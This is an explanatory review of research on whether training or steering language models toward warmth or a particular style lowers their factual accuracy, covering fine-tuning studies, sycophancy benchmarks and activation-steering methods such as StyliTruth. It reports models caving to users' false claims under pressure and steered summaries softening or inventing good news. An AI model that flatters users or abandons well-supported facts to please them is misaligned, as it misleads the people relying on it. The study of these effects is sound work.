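The results don't show the pattern that Ibrahim and colleagues found. Emotional language lowered Llama's trivia score by 4 points before warm training and by 5 after. It lowered the medical reasoning score by 14 points before warm training and by only 4 after. The original model sometimes directed the user to a crisis service instead of answering an emotional medical question. Emotional language raised honesty scores on MASK in every model tested.

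However, the EMOFACT results can't rule out Ibrahim and colleagues' finding. Shi and colleagues didn't use EMOFACT on any of the models trained on ShareGPT, the models most like those in the earlier study. They also didn't combine the emotional sentences with false factual beliefs, where the earlier study found some of its largest losses in accuracy.

They also trained one model, Qwen2.5 7B, with a reward mainly for empathy. Its score for empathetic counselling rose from 3.59 to 3.92 out of 5. Trivia accuracy fell from 35% to 29% and MASK honesty from 26% to 20%, while accuracy on misconceptions stayed the same and medical accuracy rose by 2 points. This was a single run with no comparison run that rewarded a neutral tone, so Shi and colleagues' objection to the earlier study also applies to this result.

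### Can both studies be right?

Cold training on ShareGPT left the accuracy of Qwen 32B and GPT-4o almost unchanged and slightly improved that of Llama 70B, which suggests that fine-tuning on ShareGPT does not always make models less accurate. But nobody has tested cold training on the 8-billion-parameter models that Shi and colleagues used, or published results for larger models trained on unchanged replies.

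Small models may lose accuracy more easily. Llama 8B was the only model in the earlier study to do worse on MMLU after warm training. Shi and colleagues also trained their models more heavily, with about five times as many conversations per model, counting repeated passes, and twice the learning rate used for the open models in the earlier study. The DeepSeek model normally reasons at length before answering, but ChatGPT's replies contain no such reasoning. Training on them may have disrupted this reasoning, which would help to explain the model's 27-point loss in maths.

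The studies also measured accuracy differently. Shi and colleagues used multiple-choice questions for misconceptions and medicine, while Ibrahim and colleagues used free-text answers. Most of Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models also did well on multiple-choice questions, so a test in that format could miss much of the harm to accuracy.

Both studies tested Llama 3.1 8B. In the earlier study, warm training lowered its score by 0.3 points on plain questions but by 13 points when the user was sad. Shi and colleagues' control shows that training on unchanged replies can also lower the model's scores on plain questions. It doesn't show whether such training would make the model worse at answering sad users, so the larger drop remains unexplained.

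There are plausibly two effects. Fine-tuning on poorly matched data can damage small models whatever the tone, while warmth can make a model less likely to contradict people, especially people who are upset or mistaken. Shi and colleagues have good evidence for the first effect. The evidence for the second is weaker, but it comes from the cold models, the warm prompts and the honesty scores on MASK.

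### An experiment that could settle it

To settle the question, researchers would have one model rewrite every reply in a set of conversations as a neutral paraphrase, a warm reply and a cold reply, so that the writer and the amount of rewriting were the same. People would check a large sample of the rewrites against the originals, claim by claim. The researchers would then train small and large models on each version with identical settings, repeating each run several times. They would test the models on free-text answers to users who write plainly, express sadness or state a mistaken belief.

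If mismatched data is the main cause, the neutral and warm models should lose about the same amount of accuracy for every kind of user. If warmth is the main cause, the neutral models should stay close to the originals while the warm models get worse, particularly with sad or mistaken users. The result might well depend on model size, which would explain why the two studies disagree.

Two simpler tests would help. Ibrahim and colleagues could train Llama 70B and Qwen 32B on the original replies from their 1,617 conversations. Shi and colleagues could give the models they trained on ShareGPT the sad and mistaken messages from the earlier study.

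### What happens when recent models put accuracy first?

Neither training study included a model from the second half of 2026. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, tested eight recent models, including Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They asked the reverse question, whether a model that stops agreeing with people also becomes colder, without training any of the models to be warm.

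In each of 500 scenarios, another language model plays a user who sends five messages and reacts to the replies. The user might insist that the Earth is flat and mention being humiliated for saying so. A good reply would say that the Earth is round and acknowledge the humiliation. A judge model scores each conversation for sycophancy and, separately, for how well the replies respond to what the user has shared.

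With an ordinary prompt, the models were sycophantic in 26% to 64% of the scenarios designed to test this. A prompt telling them to prioritise accuracy reduced sycophancy in all eight. It fell from 64.4% to 7.4% in Gemini 3.8 Flash and from 27.4% to 3.1% in GPT-6 Astra. But all eight models also failed more often to respond properly to the user's feelings or circumstances. The increase was statistically significant in five:

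| Model | Failures with ordinary prompt | Failures with accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5.5% | 41.8% |
| Grok 4.6 | 26.4% | 40.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 25.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.9% | 15.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.8% | 12.8% |

These rates don't measure how often the problems occur in everyday use, because Pulipaka and colleagues chose difficult scenarios. Besides factual error, their definition of sycophancy includes excessive praise and advice that the evidence doesn't justify. The most common failure, though, was giving up a well-supported position under pressure, which happened in a third of the sycophancy scenarios with the ordinary prompt.

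Conversation length also matters. About 94% of the sycophantic failures came after the model's first reply. Ibrahim et al. and Shi et al. mostly tested replies to a single message, so they could have missed models that answer correctly at first and then give in to the user.

Pulipaka and colleagues also wrote a balanced prompt, which asks for both firmness and proportionate warmth, and tested it on four models. Sycophancy fell by about half or more compared with the ordinary prompt, to 24.9% in Gemini 3.8 Flash and 8.2% in GPT-6 Astra, and no model became colder. Sycophancy was still 5 to 18 points lower with the accuracy prompt. The researchers had tuned the balanced prompt to their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere. But a developer could use the same approach and check both firmness and warmth over several turns.

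## What happens to facts when style is steered inside the network?

Activation steering adjusts a model's activations while the model writes. The same activations determine both the tone of a reply and the facts in it, such as a ticket price.

### Making and adding a steering vector

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, usually several dozen. Each layer reads a long list of numbers, called the *residual stream*, and adds its results to it. A *steering vector* is a list of numbers of the same length.

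A vector for cheerfulness is the model's average activations on cheerful texts minus its average activations on plain ones. For each new token, a program multiplies this vector by a number, λ, and adds the result to the activations at a chosen layer. Developers often choose a layer near the middle of the network. A negative λ steers the model away from cheerfulness.

The vector contains every average difference between the two sets of texts, including unintended ones. If the cheerful texts are vaguer, the vector will also push towards vagueness. Braun and colleagues tried to avoid this by having Claude 3 Sonnet write matched pairs, such as a simple and a sophisticated summary of the same article. They used 100 pairs for most vectors.

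A steering vector made from too few examples is unreliable. Glazer, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs*, made a vector for creative writing from 50 pairs of prompts. Vectors made from five of those pairs had a cosine similarity of about 0.5 to the 50-pair vector, while vectors made from 40 reached at least 0.96.

### Why a stronger push can change the facts

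Suppose a layer has only two numbers. One tracks how cheerful the text is, and the other tracks how closely it follows the museum's leaflet. Plain texts average (1, 2) and cheerful texts average (4, 1), because the cheerful examples were a little loose with details. The steering vector is

(4, 1) − (1, 2) = (3, −1)

Suppose also that the model copies the price from the leaflet whenever the second number is above 0.5, and otherwise guesses.

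| λ | Cheerfulness | Following the leaflet | Price in the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | Copied |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | Copied |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | Copied |
| 2 | 7 | 0 | Guessed |

The second number falls steadily, but the price stays correct up to a point and then suddenly becomes wrong. A developer who tested only up to λ = 1 would see no harm.

At λ = 2, cheerfulness is also at 7, far above the average of 4 for real cheerful text. Later layers have had little or no training on such values, so the output could go wrong even if the vector were exactly (3, 0). Braun and colleagues think this is probably why strong steering damaged their summaries.

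In the museum example, the cosine similarity between the cheerful vector and the direction away from the leaflet is 1/√10, or about 0.32. Real layers have thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same. Glazer and colleagues compared their creativity vector with one that separates wrong answers to trivia questions from right ones. The cosine similarity was 0.69 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.74 in Qwen2.5 7B. Steering towards creativity lowered accuracy on TriviaQA, and steering away from it raised accuracy.

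| λ | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 54.2% | 50.0% |
| 0 | 50.2% | 45.0% |
| 1 | 46.2% | 37.5% |
| 2 | 44.0% | 33.8% |

Answers had to match a reference word or phrase exactly, so unusual phrasing may account for some of the drop.

However, overlap between vectors is only a rough guide to side effects. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered about 50 behaviours in each of three small models, and another model judged the effects on 67 behaviours. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a significant side effect, but similarity between vectors explained at most 23% of the variation. One reason is that side effects can depend on which of the two behaviours the developer steers. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less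 thorough. Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so it can't predict both results.

About 64% of the variation followed a single pattern, a trade-off between elaborate and terse answers. Ong and colleagues didn't check facts, but a tone that also makes a model terser would probably make it leave some out.

The total unintended movement across many directions may predict damage better than a comparison of two vectors. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) reports a correlation stronger than −0.9 between such a total and accuracy on six benchmarks for Qwen2.5 14B.

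### Summaries at increasing strength

Braun and colleagues tested faithfulness using summaries, which can be checked against their sources. They steered 13 open models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, to change the topic, sentiment, toxicity or readability of summaries of chats, news articles and scientific papers.

In one check on readability, GPT-5 mini rated summaries from 0 to 1. A positive λ pushes towards simple language, and a negative λ towards complex language.

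| λ | Simplicity | Faithfulness | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.06 | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| −1 | 0.17 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| 1.5 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.27 |

Steering at λ = 0.5 made the summaries about as simple as they ever got, with almost no damage to the facts. Values above 1 damaged the facts without making the language any simpler. Steering toward complex language showed much the same pattern, with most of the change in style happening by λ = −1.

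People also counted contradictions of the source in 25 news summaries per setting, with λ at 1.5 or −1.5.

| Model | Unsteered | More negative | More positive | More complex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 4 | 10 | 9 | 7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |

Braun and colleagues conclude that steering sentiment is riskier than steering readability, because a positive summary of bad news may require inventing good news. That is plausible, but the differences, 10 against 7 and 3 against 2, are too small to establish it. The increase over the unsteered summaries is clearer, at least for the smaller model.

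One of their examples is an article about the airline Finnair, which had to backtrack after denying that it flew over Ukraine. The unsteered 1B model wrote that people had criticised the airline. With positive steering at a strength of 1.5, it wrote that Finnair "was praised for its efforts to reassure passengers". Qwen3 32B, a much larger model, made a subtler change at a strength of only 1. Its unsteered summary of a chat mentioned a man's "toxic work environment", but the positive version mentioned only "work frustrations". A count of contradictions would probably miss this kind of softening.

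Toxicity was the hardest property to steer, presumably because safety training had taught the models to avoid it. Llama 3.1 8B became noticeably toxic only at steering strengths above 2, and by then its text was breaking down.

### Is a prompt safer?

In small models, steering outperforms prompting mainly at strengths that risk distorting the facts. On a sentiment scale from −1 to 1, Llama 3.2 1B's summaries averaged −0.08 with a neutral prompt and 0.27 with a prompt asking for optimism. When the model was steered with the neutral prompt, they averaged 0.20 at a steering strength of λ = 1 and 0.79 at λ = 2.

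Braun and colleagues recommend combining a prompt with weak steering. With a prompt, Gemma 3 12B reached a sentiment of about 0.5 at a steering strength of λ = 0.5, whereas steering alone needed a λ of about 1.5 to reach the same sentiment. They also tried turning steering off for any token where the activations already showed enough of the style, which reduced the damage but weakened the style.

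Prompting hardly affected the summaries' fluency or their similarity to reference summaries. The hand count of contradictions covered only steering, so the evidence that prompting is more faithful is indirect.

Tests disagree about whether steering or prompting better preserves accuracy. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) tested Auto Steer, a tool from the company Goodfire. It uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks activations down into many separate features, and adjusts the features that match a requested style, rather than using a mean difference. Across 14 styles, Llama 3.1 8B answered 46% of 171 MMLU questions correctly with Auto Steer and 66% with a prompt. Llama 3.3 70B scored 73% with Auto Steer and 87% with a prompt.

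Accuracy depended heavily on the style. With Auto Steer, the smaller model scored 61% when steered to be concise, 32% when humorous and 25%, no better than guessing, when "educational". But its coherence also fell to 2.24 out of 5, and an answer without the required tag counted as wrong, so some of the lost accuracy reflects broken text rather than factual errors.

*Memory Inception* (2026) found the opposite with Qwen3-30B-A3B. Steering the model with mean-difference vectors for six manners, including warm and curt, kept its MMLU score within half a point of the original 76.8%. Prompting it to be formal lowered the score to 71.8%, and prompting it to be anxious lowered it to 70.6%.

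A steering vector too weak to change the tone would also leave a knowledge score unchanged, so a fair test has to compare methods at the same strength of style change. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), a set of tests for steering methods, partly addresses this by plotting lost accuracy against how strongly the output shows the target concept.

### Answers to school questions

Teachers might want a tutor that is encouraging with one pupil and strict with another. In *Persona Matters*, Wu and Henriksson (2026) tested how steering a model toward such personas affects its short answers. They gave three models ten science and English questions from school tests for grades 8 to 10, each with its marking rubric and any source text.

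Wu and Henriksson steered the models towards seven traits: evil, apathetic, hallucinating, humorous, impolite, optimistic and sycophantic. They also steered towards each trait's opposite, such as "serious" for "humorous". All steering used a strength of 2. Each model wrote 1,500 answers, including unsteered ones for comparison. GPT-5.2 marked the answers against the rubrics, and Wu and Henriksson converted the marks to a scale from 0 to 1.

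| Model | Most harmful trait | Change in score | Steered versions with a significant change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | Humorous | −0.420 | 13 of 14 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Evil | −0.443 | 7 of 14 |
| Qwen3 32B | Hallucinating | −0.063 | 0 of 14 |

Steering toward any of the seven opposite traits lowered Qwen3 4B's scores, with "serious" and "factual" among the most harmful. If the vectors changed only style, steering away from hallucination should have helped, or at least done no harm. Wu and Henriksson conclude that the vectors often act as general disturbances, which fits the idea that any large push can move activations out of their usual range.

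English answers were affected more than science answers. For Qwen3 4B, the average change in either direction was 0.261 for English and 0.070 for science, a 3.7-fold gap. The paper's abstract emphasises an elevenfold gap in Qwen3 32B (0.105 against 0.010), but the 4B result is better evidence because none of the traits had a significant overall effect on the 32B model.

Wu and Henriksson attribute the gap to the structure of the tasks. A question about how substances cross a cell membrane has a narrow set of acceptable points, while an essay on censorship requires the writer to choose evidence, build an argument and frame it, and a persona can affect each of those choices. The science answers may also have suffered less because a model could earn marks by restating points listed in the rubric.

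The steered answers included fabricated evidence, contradictions and harmful reframings of facts. Wu and Henriksson don't say how often these errors occurred, and rubric scores can't show it, because a humorous answer with no false statements could still lose marks for joking instead of answering.

Steering also affected how the models marked other answers. When gpt-oss-20b was the marker, steering it away from evil raised the average score by 0.233, and steering it towards "factual" lowered it by 0.101. A pupil would probably take the score as a measure of the answer, though part of it came from the marker's persona.

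### Steering during training

Wu and Henriksson used *persona vectors*, a method that researchers in Anthropic's Fellows Program introduced in 2025. It takes a plain-language description of a trait and automatically generates the prompts and replies needed to compute a vector for it. Developers can suppress a trait such as sycophancy by subtracting its vector while the model writes, but this can damage the model's general knowledge.

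The alternative, *preventative steering*, adds the vector for the unwanted trait during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that the model then needs to change less in that direction to fit the training data. Suppose fitting the training examples requires a sycophancy level of 3 and the model starts at 1. Ordinary training would change the parameters to add the other 2. If the vector adds it instead, the parameters can stay as they were, and removing the vector returns the model to 1.

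In a follow-up experiment, the Fellows Program researchers tested both methods on facts. They trained Qwen2.5 7B on 1,000 facts newer than its original training data. Learning to state unfamiliar facts can make a model more likely to invent others, so they used a hallucination vector to bring the rate of invention back to its original level.

| Version of Qwen2.5 7B | Accuracy on the new facts |
|---|---|
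| Before fine-tuning | about 6% |
| After fine-tuning | 93% |
| Fine-tuned, then steered while writing | 37% |
| Fine-tuned with preventative steering | 79% |

Steering the model while it wrote also substantially lowered its MMLU score, but preventative steering largely preserved it. Steering a model away from making things up can also suppress true facts it has only just learned, so a museum that trains a model on its latest exhibition could find that the model loses facts about it.

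*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) tested preventative steering on three models. MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 points across steering strengths. But the method only partly reduced hallucination in models trained on hallucinated answers. Their hallucination scores stayed above 96% at strengths up to 1.25 and were still between 70% and 95% at a strength of 3. The effect may have been weaker than in the follow-up experiment because Tang and colleagues steered one layer, whereas the follow-up steered all of them.

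These results also show that MMLU reveals little about invented content. In Qwen2.5 14B, the hallucination score fell by more than 25 points while the MMLU score hardly changed. MMLU also didn't reflect changes in how often the models complied with harmful requests. The success rate of such requests fell from 72.3% to 4.4% in Qwen2.5 7B with the hallucination vector, while sycophancy steering slightly raised it in Llama 3.1 8B.

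### When steering raises the score

Steering doesn't always reduce accuracy. In *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?*, Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) used vectors for eight problem-solving roles, such as planner and verifier. They looked for links between correct answers and the strength of each role in different paragraphs of a model's reasoning. They then strengthened or weakened the five most informative roles in the corresponding paragraphs and tested each model on 504 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

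| Model | Unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 63.3% | 64.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 62.3% | 64.5% |
| Llama 3.1 Nemotron Nano 8B | 44.4% | 48.8% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 53.0% | 38.5% |

The gains amount to about 4, 11 and 22 questions, and the smaller ones could easily be chance. The loss of about 73 questions by Phi-4-reasoning is much less likely to be chance. Phi-4-reasoning had the highest strength setting of the four models (2.5), and the Nemotron model, which gained the most, had the lowest (0.5). These settings aren't directly comparable, because vectors differ in length between models. Herrmann and colleagues chose the layers and strengths using a different set of personas, so a better choice might have avoided the loss.

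The experiment shows that a vector can leave a model's knowledge intact or even help the model use it. But this vector targeted a planner's way of working rather than a tone of voice, and it was designed to raise accuracy, unlike a vector for cheerfulness.

Even steering a model toward honesty can lower its accuracy. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that one method lowered Llama 3.3 70B's MMLU score by about 16 points when steering for honesty, but by only 4 when steering for compassion. The method misclassified ordinary text as needing correction and steered it too strongly. Another method kept the score within about 3 points of the original for both traits.

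### Which experiments measured facts?

Only some of these experiments checked facts directly. The others measured something related, such as essay quality or the ability to pick the right option.

| Experiment | Basis for the answers | Measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braun and colleagues | Supplied source | Contradictions counted by people | 25 summaries per setting |
| Glazer and colleagues | Model's own knowledge | Short trivia answers | Penalises unusual wording |
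| Anthropic Fellows Program follow-up | Newly learned facts | Answers to reworded questions | One small model |
| Wu and Henriksson | Question, rubric and any source text | Rubric score | Doesn't count false statements |
| Sprejer and colleagues | Model's own knowledge | Multiple choice | Counts missing answer tags as errors |
| Herrmann and colleagues | Model's own knowledge | Multiple choice | Steers reasoning roles, not tone |

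The direct measurements all showed that steering could reduce factual accuracy, and the evidence is strongest for the effect of steering strength. In Braun and colleagues' summaries, the loss was small at strengths up to about 1 and steep beyond 1.5. Those numbers don't transfer to other models or vectors, so a developer has to find the limit for each combination.

Steering generally harmed larger models less, but one 70-billion-parameter model still lost 16 points. There is less evidence about how the effect varies by task. It suggests that a steered museum guide would be more likely to make errors when explaining why a painting matters than when giving the opening hours, although none of these experiments counted false statements in both kinds of answer.

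## Can style and truth be separated inside the network?

A steering vector for Shakespearean English may also push a model towards false answers. If style and truth have different directions in the activations, a developer might be able to change one without changing the other. StyliTruth tries to do this by calculating separate directions for style and truth. Two other methods from 2026 try to isolate style without measuring truth directly. In all of these experiments, the models answered from their own knowledge, without a source.

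### Attention heads and probes

Each layer of a language model has an attention step, in which several dozen *attention heads* work in parallel to bring in information from earlier tokens. Each head produces a short list of numbers, and the layer combines these lists and adds the result to the residual stream. When the museum's model writes a ticket price, one head might bring in the number from the leaflet while another brings in the cheerful tone of the instructions. Steering a few heads could therefore be more precise than steering the residual stream, where all this information is mixed together.

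To find out what a head's output contains, researchers can train a *linear probe*, a classifier that multiplies each number in the output by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. If a probe can tell new Shakespearean answers from plain ones, the head's output contains information about style. But the model may not use that information, so a probe can only suggest which heads are worth steering.

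### How StyliTruth works

Shen and colleagues tested StyliTruth mainly on Qwen1.5-14B-Chat, an older open model. The method has five steps:

1. Collect pairs of answers. About 4,000 pairs for each style have the same meaning, with one answer in the target style and one in plain language. Another 2,312 pairs, from the misconceptions test TruthfulQA, have one true and one false answer.
2. Train a style probe and a truth probe on every head, and select the heads where each kind of probe is most accurate. Some heads are selected for both.
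3. In each selected head, subtract the activations for one answer in each pair from those for the other, and find the K directions that account for most of the differences. These directions form a *subspace*.
4. In heads selected for both style and truth, remove the style directions from the truth differences before finding the truth directions.
5. While the model writes, push its activations along the style and truth directions, with a strength that changes from token to token.

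The fourth step is needed only if style and truth overlap. Shen and colleagues checked this by comparing the average style difference in each head with the average truth difference. The absolute cosine similarity was about 0.64 standard deviations higher in heads selected for both style and truth than in other heads (p = 0.01). Between different heads, the similarity was close to zero.

An earlier version of the paper, Shen, Sun and colleagues (2025), *Balancing Stylization and Truth via Disentangled Representation Steering*, gives a p-value of 0.0011 for the same comparison. Both versions report a test statistic of about 2.71, which can't give a two-sided p-value below about 0.007, so the later figure is more plausible. The result is reasonable but not overwhelming evidence of overlap in this model.

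The strength of each push in the fifth step is

(σ / d) × (distance to the target) × γ

Here σ measures how much the paired answers differ along the direction, d is the length of the head's output, and γ is a setting that the developer chooses. The target is the average activation for stylised answers, or for true answers in the case of a truth direction. Suppose the stylised average is 4 along some direction. A token at 1 gets a push proportional to 3, a token at 3.5 gets one proportional to only 0.5, and a token at 5 gets pushed back down towards 4. This should help avoid the extreme activations that can damage text when steering is too strong.

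### What does removing the overlap protect?

Suppose a head's output has three numbers, with style direction (1, 0, 0) and truth direction (0.6, 0.8, 0). To clean the truth direction, StyliTruth calculates how far it points along the style direction and subtracts that part:

(0.6, 0.8, 0) − 0.6 × (1, 0, 0) = (0, 0.8, 0)

The result is perpendicular to the style direction, so steering along it doesn't make the answer more or less Shakespearean. The method rescales it to length 1 for steering, which gives (0, 1, 0).

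Cleaning the truth direction stops a truth push from changing the style, but a style push still moves the activations along the original truth direction. In this example, a push of 1 along the style direction (1, 0, 0) moves them 0.6 towards truth. If the style direction were (−1, 0, 0), a push of 1 along it would move them 0.6 away from truth, even though the cleaned truth direction would be the same.

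Any protection for the truth has to come largely from the added truth push. A push of 0.75 along (0, 1, 0) would make up the loss, because 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. However, the formula for the strength doesn't calculate this correction, because it measures only the distance along the cleaned direction, which a style push in that head doesn't change. The truth push therefore may or may not be large enough.

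Shen and colleagues also plot stylised and plain answers along the truth directions. The two groups are separate before cleaning and largely overlap afterwards. They take this as evidence that style no longer affects the truth subspace. But cleaning removes the directions in which stylised and plain answers differ most, so the groups would overlap even if the stylised answers were less accurate.

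Still, cleaning seems to help in practice. When StyliTruth answered in the style of the Chinese novel *Dream of the Red Chamber*, 50.0% of its answers were both truthful and informative. That figure fell to 31.9% without cleaning, which separates style from truth, and to 20.2% with cleaning but a constant strength for every token. Without cleaning, the style and truth pushes may add up along the directions they share and move the activations too far. Overly strong pushes would also explain why a constant strength lowered the figure so much.

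They also applied the two pushes in turn, first to produce a stylised answer and then to steer a second pass towards truth. The second pass raised the share of truthful and informative answers by less than two points, to 34.7%, and removed most of the style.

### How much accuracy did it save?

The main baseline was DRESS, which also finds a style subspace and adjusts the steering strength for each token, but doesn't steer toward truthfulness. CAA adds an average difference between two sets of examples, ITI steers selected heads, and LM-Steer transforms the model's output embeddings. The table shows how often a classifier detected the target style and how often GPT-4o judged an answer both truthful and informative.

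| Method | Chinese style detected | Truthful and informative | Shakespearean style detected | Truthful and informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM-Steer | 7.5% | 59.7% | 38.8% | 23.6% |
| CAA | 96.3% | 29.2% | 81.3% | 13.9% |
| ITI | 97.5% | 9.7% | 98.8% | 19.4% |
| DRESS | 98.8% | 30.6% | 97.5% | 33.3% |
| StyliTruth | 91.3% | 50.0% | 97.5% | 38.9% |

Without steering, the model scored 68.1% in Chinese, so DRESS lost 37.5 points and StyliTruth lost 18.1, about half as much. StyliTruth's style was slightly weaker than that of DRESS, which may account for some of its smaller loss. There is no unsteered score for the Shakespearean test.

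The two languages can't be compared directly, because GPT-4o's marking instructions were more lenient in Chinese.

Much of the improvement in Chinese came from the model answering the question at all. StyliTruth raised the share of informative answers from 40.3% with DRESS to 77.8%, but the share of truthful ones only from 34.7% to 51.4%. The printed examples show the same pattern. When asked whether Apple computers can get viruses, the model steered with ITI replied in Chinese with the equivalent of "Who cares!", which leaves out the answer but makes no false claim.

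Other examples do contain false claims. In Shakespearean English, the model steered with DRESS wrote that Apple computers were once safe because "they were of a metal that could not be wrought by man". With StyliTruth, it wrote that they were less vulnerable but not immune. But one of StyliTruth's own examples repeats the myth that medieval scholars generally thought the Earth was flat.

### How many questions were there?

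Shen and colleagues don't state the number of test questions, even in the appendix. But every truthfulness score in their main comparison equals a whole number divided by 72, to four decimal places, so there were probably 72 questions. If so, StyliTruth gave 36 good answers in Chinese and DRESS gave 22, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. In Shakespearean English, StyliTruth gave 28 and DRESS gave 24, which could easily be chance. A score of 50% on 72 questions has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

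Shen and colleagues repeated both tests on three other models, Qwen2 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B. Including the main tests, StyliTruth scored higher than DRESS in all eight combinations of model and style, by an average of 9.6 points. The gain ranged from 1.4 points, for Llama in Chinese, to 19.4 points in the main Chinese test. These comparisons probably reuse the same questions, so they aren't independent, but their agreement is better evidence than the small Shakespearean gain. The tables seem to contain at least one mistake, since all eight of CAA's Chinese scores are identical for Qwen1.5 14B and Qwen2 7B, but this doesn't affect the comparison with DRESS.

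Unlike DRESS, StyliTruth also had the advantage of learning its truth directions from TruthfulQA, the source of the test questions. Even if no question appeared in both sets, those directions may be especially good at correcting popular misconceptions but do little to stop a model inventing a museum's opening date. The extra data can't explain the whole gain, because the version of StyliTruth without separation also steered towards truth but scored only one question more than DRESS in Chinese.

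### Is little information lost?

Removing the style directions also removes any information about truth that lies along them. Shen and colleagues estimate the share lost as K/d, where K is the number of style directions removed and d is the number of dimensions in the activations. They argue that the loss is negligible because K is much smaller than d.

But the best K in their tests was 64. They define d elsewhere as the size of one head's output, but they don't give its value. Models like this commonly use 128, which is also the largest K they tested. If d is 128, K/d is 64/128, and the loss under their own formula is half.

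The formula also assumes that differences in truth align with style directions no more than with any others. In the three-number example, K/d is 1/3, close to the actual loss of 0.6² = 0.36. If the truth direction were (0.8, 0.6, 0), the loss would be 0.64 but K/d would still be 1/3. StyliTruth cleans only the heads selected for both style and truth, where Shen and colleagues found more overlap than elsewhere, so the loss there could be more than K/d.

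This may not matter much in practice. With K at 16, StyliTruth's Chinese score was 48.6%, one question below its best result, and its style score was only slightly lower. If d is 128, the formula would put the loss at one eighth with K at 16, and with K at 128 it would leave no directions for truth in the heads selected for both style and truth. The model still scored 41.7% with K at 128. In that case, much of the protection may come from heads selected for truth alone, where nothing needs to be removed.

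### Steering only three heads

A developer could also try to find heads that affect style but have little to do with facts. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) report finding such heads in Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and call them Style Modulation Heads. They studied six personas: evil, sycophantic, hallucinating, humorous, passionate and "loser" (defeatist).

They first calculated a vector for each persona at many points in the network. Its direction changed sharply after one attention layer, the 20th in Qwen and the 14th in Llama, and then stayed much the same until the final layer. They then measured how much each head in that layer contributed to the persona. Suppose the layer's overall persona vector is (3, 0), made up of (2, 1) from one head, (1, 0) from another and (0, −1) from a third. The contribution score is the dot product with the overall vector:

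- First head: 2 × 3 + 1 × 0 = 6
- Second head: 1 × 3 + 0 × 0 = 3
- Third head: 0 × 3 + (−1) × 0 = 0

In each model, three heads in the chosen layer had consistently high scores. Steering these heads separately made the personas stronger.

StyliTruth, by contrast, used probes and found style information in heads throughout the network. The two results are compatible, because a probe can detect style in a head that does little to produce it. The studies also tested different kinds of style, and a literary style may depend on more heads than a humorous manner does.

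Izawa and colleagues then compared steering the three heads with steering the residual stream and other larger parts of the network. Their main score is the average persona strength a method can reach while GPT-4.1-mini rates the text at least 80 out of 100 for coherence. When they made Qwen humorous, steering the three heads scored 60.7, against 17.8 for the residual stream at the end of the layer and 29.6 for the residual stream just after attention. Steering the three heads did best in 11 of 12 tests of adding or removing a persona for Qwen, and in 9 of 12 for Llama.

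This is good evidence that steering a few heads can keep text readable, but not that it keeps the facts intact, because under the judge's instructions a completely incorrect answer can still score 100 for coherence.

Their only test of knowledge was MMLU, and a stable MMLU score doesn't even show that a steered model's replies are readable. When they steered the residual stream, scores fell by no more than half a percent for every persona except hallucination, even at strengths that made the models' ordinary replies incoherent. In one example, a humorous answer about recycling ended by repeating the word "like" endlessly.

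The MMLU results for the three heads are also unclear. When Izawa and colleagues removed a persona, the three heads preserved scores better than the residual stream. For making a model humorous, passionate or defeatist, they report in the main text that the three heads did best, but in the caption to the MMLU graphs they report that the residual stream did better.

In another experiment, Izawa and colleagues set the output of the high-scoring heads to zero while a prompt asked for a persona. The persona weakened sharply, but MMLU scores and coherence hardly changed. They conclude that these heads are separate from the parts of the network that handle factual knowledge. However, zeroing random heads in Qwen didn't lower MMLU scores or coherence either. The experiment therefore shows that the persona depends on the high-scoring heads, but not that these heads are unusually free of factual information.

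Inventing facts may sometimes involve different attention heads from tone. In Qwen, Izawa and colleagues had to steer three heads in layer 19 for the hallucination persona, but used three in layer 20 for the other five personas. In Llama, however, they used the same three heads for all six.

Finding the right heads may also be harder in larger models. In Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, heads that affected personas appeared in several layers, and neither model had a single clear layer where the persona emerged.

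### Comparing a model with itself

In *Causal-Steer*, Wang, Yao and Chen (2026) try to keep differences in content out of a steering vector. They train an adapter on text in the target style and record the model's activations on the same input with and without the adapter, so the difference should mainly reflect the style.

They repeat this for many inputs, keep the eight directions that vary most and take an average that resists outliers. For example, adding the resulting vector makes answers more complex, and subtracting it makes them simpler. The method doesn't need matched pairs of texts, and a version trained only on simple answers could make answers either simpler or more complex.

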